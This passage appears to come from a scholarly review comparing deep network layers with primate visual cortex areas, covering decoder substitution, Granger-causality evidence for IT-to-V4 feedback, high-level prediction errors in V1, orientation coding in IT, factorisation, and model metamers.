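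Their main reason is that another intervention gave a conflicting result. In 2019 Pouya Bashivan and colleagues used a network to design images that would control neurons in macaque V4. Some images had to excite a recording site beyond its usual maximum, and others had to excite one site while keeping the rest quiet. The team used the layer that standard methods match to V4, and the images controlled the neurons to a considerable extent. This successful mapping was hierarchical, unlike Sexton and Love's.

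The two results are easier to reconcile than Grujičić and Illari suggest. Bashivan and colleagues tested which images make V4 neurons respond, and Sexton and Love tested what a decoder can obtain from those responses. Mid-level patterns could cause most of V4's activity while a small part of that activity carried category information. Success with one layer also doesn't prove that another would fail. But Grujičić and Illari are right that neither experiment can establish a unique match between layers and areas, especially since VGG-16 was not built on a hypothesis about which layer should match which area.

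### Feedback from IT to V4

Sexton and Love offer a similar reconciliation and propose a mechanism for it. Most activity in V4 could reflect the incoming image, while signals about category arrive later from IT. Shared-variance methods would detect the image-driven activity, and substitution would detect the category signals.

To test this, they divided the macaque recordings into 10-millisecond intervals. Each image appeared for 100 milliseconds, followed by a gap of the same length. Firing increased in V4 shortly before it increased in IT. From about 70 milliseconds after the image appeared, activity from either area could bring VGG-16's output closer to its output for the image.

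They then used *Granger causality*, which tests whether the past of one signal helps predict another. Let $k_t$ measure how far the output driven by an area's activity at time $t$ is from the output for the image. A regression first predicts V4's value from V4's own past, and a second one adds the past of IT:

$$k^{\text{V4}}_t = \sum_{i=1}^{p} a_i\, k^{\text{V4}}_{t-i} + \sum_{i=1}^{p} b_i\, k^{\text{IT}}_{t-i} + \varepsilon_t$$

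If the terms with $b_i$ improve the prediction, IT "Granger-causes" V4. The influence ran first from V4 to IT for raw spike counts, and first from IT to V4 for the category-related measure. Later, it ran in both directions for both measures. Sexton and Love had predicted this pattern would appear if the image signal travels up the ventral stream and the category signal comes back down.

Granger causality measures how well one signal predicts another, so differences in noise can look like feedback. Suppose V4 and IT both follow the same category signal from a third source, with no connection between them. If the recordings measure the signal precisely in IT and poorly in V4, IT's past will predict V4's present better than V4's own past does. Spike counts showed the opposite order, which makes it less likely that the V4 recordings were simply worse overall. But noise could still explain the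 result if category information is weaker in V4 than in IT. Cooling or silencing IT and checking whether V4 still drives VGG-16 as well as before would test feedback directly.

### High-level surprise in V1

Experiments on expectation also provide evidence for feedback. In *High-level visual prediction errors in early visual cortex* (Richter, Kietzmann and de Lange, 2024), 33 people learned to associate each of eight letters with a particular image, which followed the letter half the time. Each of the other seven images was one seventh as likely to follow. Participants responded faster to expected images, so they had learned the associations.

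Visual cortex tends to respond more strongly to unexpected images. Richter and colleagues asked which differences from the expected image caused the increase. Someone who expects a certain guitar might instead see a guitar turned to a different angle, which has different edges but is in the same category, or a woman whose outline shares edges with the expected guitar. The turned guitar should cause the larger response in V1 if V1 compares incoming edges with expected ones, whereas the woman should if later areas make the comparison and send the result back to V1.

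Richter and colleagues measured the differences with a version of AlexNet trained on ecoset, another large set of photographs. They used the second layer for low-level differences and the eighth and final layer for high-level ones. In separate trials without any expectations, the network's layers matched visual areas in the usual way.

For unexpected images, the response in V1 increased with the high-level difference. No area of visual cortex showed a significant increase with the low-level difference. The standardised effect of the high-level difference was 1.18 in V1, 0.55 in the lateral occipital complex and 0.45 in later areas. The regression also included the low-level difference, whether the two images differed in animacy, and how far their names differed in meaning, so these factors should not explain the effect of the high-level difference.

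Surprise could also increase arousal or attention, which might raise activity throughout visual cortex. In a control analysis, voxels that carried little or no information about the images did not respond more to high-level surprise. This is evidence against a general increase, but attention could still act mainly on the voxels that respond to the image. For low-level surprise in V1, the Bayes factor of 0.58 only slightly favours no effect over an effect, while the evidence for an effect of high-level surprise is much stronger.

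fMRI is too slow to show when the signal reached V1, so Richter and colleagues infer feedback from the kind of feature involved. But V1 matched early layers in one part of the experiment and followed a late layer in another, in the same people. An area therefore need not have a single best layer, which complicates the claim of order without reversing it. V1 may process edges first and receive a signal about the object afterwards.

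### Testing changes instead of images

In the preprint *Beyond Object-Level Alignment*, Kamitani (2026) tested whether brains and networks represent the same changes between images, such as from dark to bright or from inanimate to animate. The preprint found an ordered match in a dataset that Sexton and Love had also used.

The method starts with a separate embedding, for instance from a model that represents captions. Let $\Delta$ be the change between two images in that embedding. One linear mapping, $\Phi_B$, predicts the corresponding change in brain activity, and another, $\Phi_M$, predicts the change in a network layer. A third, $\eta$, translates brain activity into the layer. If the brain and the layer represent the change in the same way, both routes to the layer should give the same result:

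$$\eta\big(\Phi_B(\Delta)\big) \approx \Phi_M(\Delta)$$

The score is the average mismatch between the two routes, divided by the mismatch after shuffling the pairs of images. It also includes the same test in the opposite direction. A score of 0 means a perfect match, and 1 means a match no better than chance.

In a comparison of fMRI data from five people with three networks (AlexNet, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16), low-level changes such as brightness matched best between early visual areas and shallow layers, while semantic changes matched best between later areas and deep layers. Changes between animate and inanimate had the best score, 0.39, and the next-best type of change scored 0.52 (lower is better). These results support the claim that the order of layers matches the order of visual areas and, unlike an overall similarity score, show which properties produce the match.

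The preprint does not contradict Sexton and Love's finding that V1 can drive late layers, because a small amount of category information in V1 may be enough to drive them without making V1 the best match for semantic changes. The test depends more on shared variance than its formulation suggests. All three mappings are linear regressions on responses to the same photographs, so the two routes will tend to agree whenever the area and the layer both carry the property clearly. Nobody edited the photographs to change one property at a time, so a change towards "animate" may also include changes in texture and background. Kamitani treats the choice of embedding as part of the question, because the embedding determines which changes the method can test.

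### Orientation, position and size in later areas

The claim of loss predicts that simple properties fade on the way to IT. *Re-emergence of orientation coding in primate IT cortex and deep networks* (Karami, Nigam and colleagues, 2026) tested this with orientation, the property most closely associated with V1. The researchers scanned two macaques while the animals viewed full-screen stripes tilted at either 45 or 135 degrees. A linear classifier had to tell the two orientations apart from the pattern of voxels in each area, with chance at 50%.

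| Area | Monkey R | Monkey P |
|---|---|---|
| V1 | 66.1% | 66.5% |
| V2 | 60.0% | 67.5% |
| V3 | 57.5% (not significant) | 63.2% |
| V4 | 59.4% | 67.3% |
| TEO | 63.8% | 57.2% |
| TE | 59.9% | 59.4% |

Classifier accuracy was significant in both parts of IT (TEO and TE) in both animals, but not in three areas outside the ventral stream. The information was also more spread out in later areas. In V1 and V2, a small group of voxels with clear preferences contained most of it, while in later areas the classifier needed many weaker voxels to reach its best accuracy.

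These results are evidence against a complete loss of orientation information. They don't show how much remains, because the quality of the fMRI signal differs between areas and 60% accuracy can reflect either weak orientation information or a noisy measurement. The accuracies don't fully support the "re-emergence" in the paper's title. In monkey P, accuracy was lower in IT than in V4, and in monkey R, the dip in the middle areas was no larger than the variation between test folds. The clustering of orientation-sensitive voxels on the cortex fits re-emergence better. The clusters were small and numerous in V1 and V2, larger and fewer in V3 and V4, and smaller and more numerous again in IT.

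In IT, voxels that responded to faces, bodies and objects alike preferred one orientation more strongly than voxels that responded to only one of these categories. These mixed voxels also had stronger connections with earlier areas and within IT, judged by how correlated their activity was while the screen was blank. Karami and colleagues suggest that they are "hubs", which receive low-level information and distribute it to more specialised parts of IT. The correlations were small, though. Within IT they averaged 0.041 for the mixed voxels and 0.021 for the specialised ones in monkey R, and 0.021 and 0.014 in monkey P.

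They then looked for the same result in convolutional networks that score well on a benchmark of similarity to the brain. In each network's penultimate layer, they measured how much each unit's response differed between the two striped patterns. The average difference was 0.18 for units that responded to all three categories, 0.16 for those that responded to two and 0.14 for those that responded to one. Only the difference between the three-category and one-category units was significant. Earlier layers also had more influence on the mixed units.

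The parallel with the brain is limited to this relation between mixed responses and orientation. Karami and colleagues measured orientation only in the penultimate layer, so their results don't show whether it weakens in the middle layers and returns later. The relation may arise simply because a unit that responds strongly to everything tends to show larger differences between any two patterns, even if it is no more selective for orientation. Dividing each difference by the unit's overall response would test this, and testing untrained networks would show whether the relation depends on training.

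Electrode recordings support the idea that IT retains simple properties. In *Shape Similarity, Better than Semantic Membership, Accounts for the Structure of Visual Object Representations*, IT activity carried information about an object's luminance, area and aspect ratio as well as its shape. Rats seem to differ, at least for luminance. In *Emergence of transformation-tolerant representations of visual objects in rat lateral extrastriate cortex*, information about luminance declined along the areas after V1, with almost no loss of higher-level information. The evidence therefore doesn't support a general rule that visual systems keep low-level properties, or a general rule that they discard them.

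Ha Hong and colleagues reported a stronger result in 2016, in *Explicit information for category-orthogonal object properties increases along the ventral stream*. They recorded from macaques viewing objects against natural backgrounds and found the objects' position, size and pose easier to decode from IT than from earlier areas. A hierarchical network showed the same trend. This contradicts the claim that later stages lose information about these properties, which became easier to decode along with category.

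The position of an object is often not a low-level property. A small patch of pixels can show where a bright dot is on a black screen, but to locate a car in a cluttered street, a system has to work out which edges belong to the car. Hong and colleagues' result is therefore compatible with a decline in local information. Orientation is a more direct test of whether that information survives.

### Keeping a property in a separate subspace

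*Factorisation* explains how IT could become better both at recognising an object at any position and at signalling that position. In factorisation, a population of neurons represents two properties along separate directions, so that a change in one does not interfere with reading the other. *Invariance*, by contrast, removes the effect of a property from the responses.

For example, two units might respond as follows to an apple or a clock on the left or right of an image:

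| Code | Apple, left | Apple, right | Clock, left | Clock, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invariant | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (−1, 0) | (−1, 0) |
| Factorised | (1, −3) | (1, 3) | (−1, −3) | (−1, 3) |
| Entangled | (−1.4, −1.8) | (3.4, 1.8) | (−3.4, −1.8) | (1.4, 1.8) |

In the invariant code, the first unit identifies the object but nothing indicates its position. In the factorised code, the first unit still identifies the object and the second indicates its position. In the entangled code, position affects both units, so the first unit gives the wrong sign for an apple on the left and for a clock on the right.

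One measure of factorisation is the share of the variance caused by a property that lies outside the subspace used by the others:

$$F = 1 - \frac{\text{variance caused by position within the identity subspace}}{\text{total variance caused by position}}$$

The identity subspace here is the first unit. In the factorised code, position causes a variance of 9, all of it in the second unit, so $F = 1$. In the entangled code, position causes a variance of $2.4^2 = 5.76$ in the first unit and $1.8^2 = 3.24$ in the second, so $F = 1 - 5.76/9 = 0.36$.

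A linear classifier can still identify every object in the entangled code, by computing $0.6h_1 - 0.8h_2$ from the two units' responses $h_1$ and $h_2$. But its output is only 0.6 for apples and −0.6 for clocks, compared with 1 and −1 in the factorised code. Noise therefore causes more errors, and a classifier needs more examples to find the right combination. A test of whether two properties are linearly decodable would miss this benefit of factorisation.

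The directions need not coincide with individual units. If the factorised code were rotated so that each unit became a mixture of the original two, both units would respond to identity and position, but $F$ would remain 1. Karami and colleagues' mixed voxels are therefore compatible with factorisation but not evidence for it. To test for factorisation, researchers would have to vary orientation and category independently and measure the angle between the directions in which they change the response. Recordings from macaques suggest that the brain uses both strategies, since invariance and the factorisation of object identity both increase from V4 to IT.

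Through factorisation, a network or brain can make category easier to read with depth by encoding position and pose separately from it, without removing them. Finding that category is easier to read in later layers therefore doesn't show that position and pose have been lost.

### Images that a late layer cannot distinguish

If late layers discard some information, it matters whether they discard what people also ignore. Jenelle Feather and colleagues tested this in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (2023). A *model metamer* is an image that produces nearly the same activations at a chosen layer as a photograph does, although its pixels may be very different. If $\phi_\ell(x)$ is the activation of layer $\ell$ for a photograph $x$, the method searches for an image $x'$ that minimises

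$$\big\|\phi_\ell(x') - \phi_\ell(x)\big\|^2$$

The search starts from noise, as in feature visualisation, but adjusts the image to match a whole layer's response to one photograph instead of to excite a single unit. People then try to name the object in the new image, called a metamer. If a late layer discards only information that people ignore, they should recognise an apple in every metamer made from a photograph of an apple.

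People often could not recognise metamers from late layers, whether the networks were trained with or without labels. Changes to the networks made the metamers easier to recognise but did not remove the difference from human vision. Other networks also tended not to recognise the metamers that people failed to recognise, which suggests that each network ignores some things that its task did not require it to ignore.

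This result qualifies the claim of loss differently from the IT recordings. Late layers become insensitive to many changes in the image, including some that make the object unrecognizable to people. Reduced sensitivity to detail is therefore not enough for a match with the brain, because the network may be insensitive to details that people need to recognize the object.

Encoding models can easily miss such a difference. Suppose a brain area responds to the brightness of one patch, $x_1$, and a network layer contains only the sum $x_1 + x_2$ for two neighbouring patches. Neighbouring patches in photographs tend to have similar brightness. If they vary equally and correlate at 0.9, the layer predicts the brain response with a correlation of

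$$\sqrt{\frac{1 + 0.9}{2}} \approx 0.97$$

The layer responds identically to the images (2, 2) and (4, 0), but the brain's response to the second is twice as large. Photographs rarely contain the second combination, so a regression fitted and tested on photographs would not reveal this mismatch. Feather and colleagues found that a network's scores on standard brain benchmarks did not predict how recognisable its metamers were.

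An unrecognisable metamer is stronger evidence than a recognisable one. It shows that people depend on something the layer barely responds to, however the search produced the image. A recognisable metamer might only mean that the search stopped at an image that happened to look right. The activations also match only approximately, so a metamer may differ from the photograph in something the layer represents weakly but a sensitive decoder could still recover, as with colour in AlexNet's last layer.
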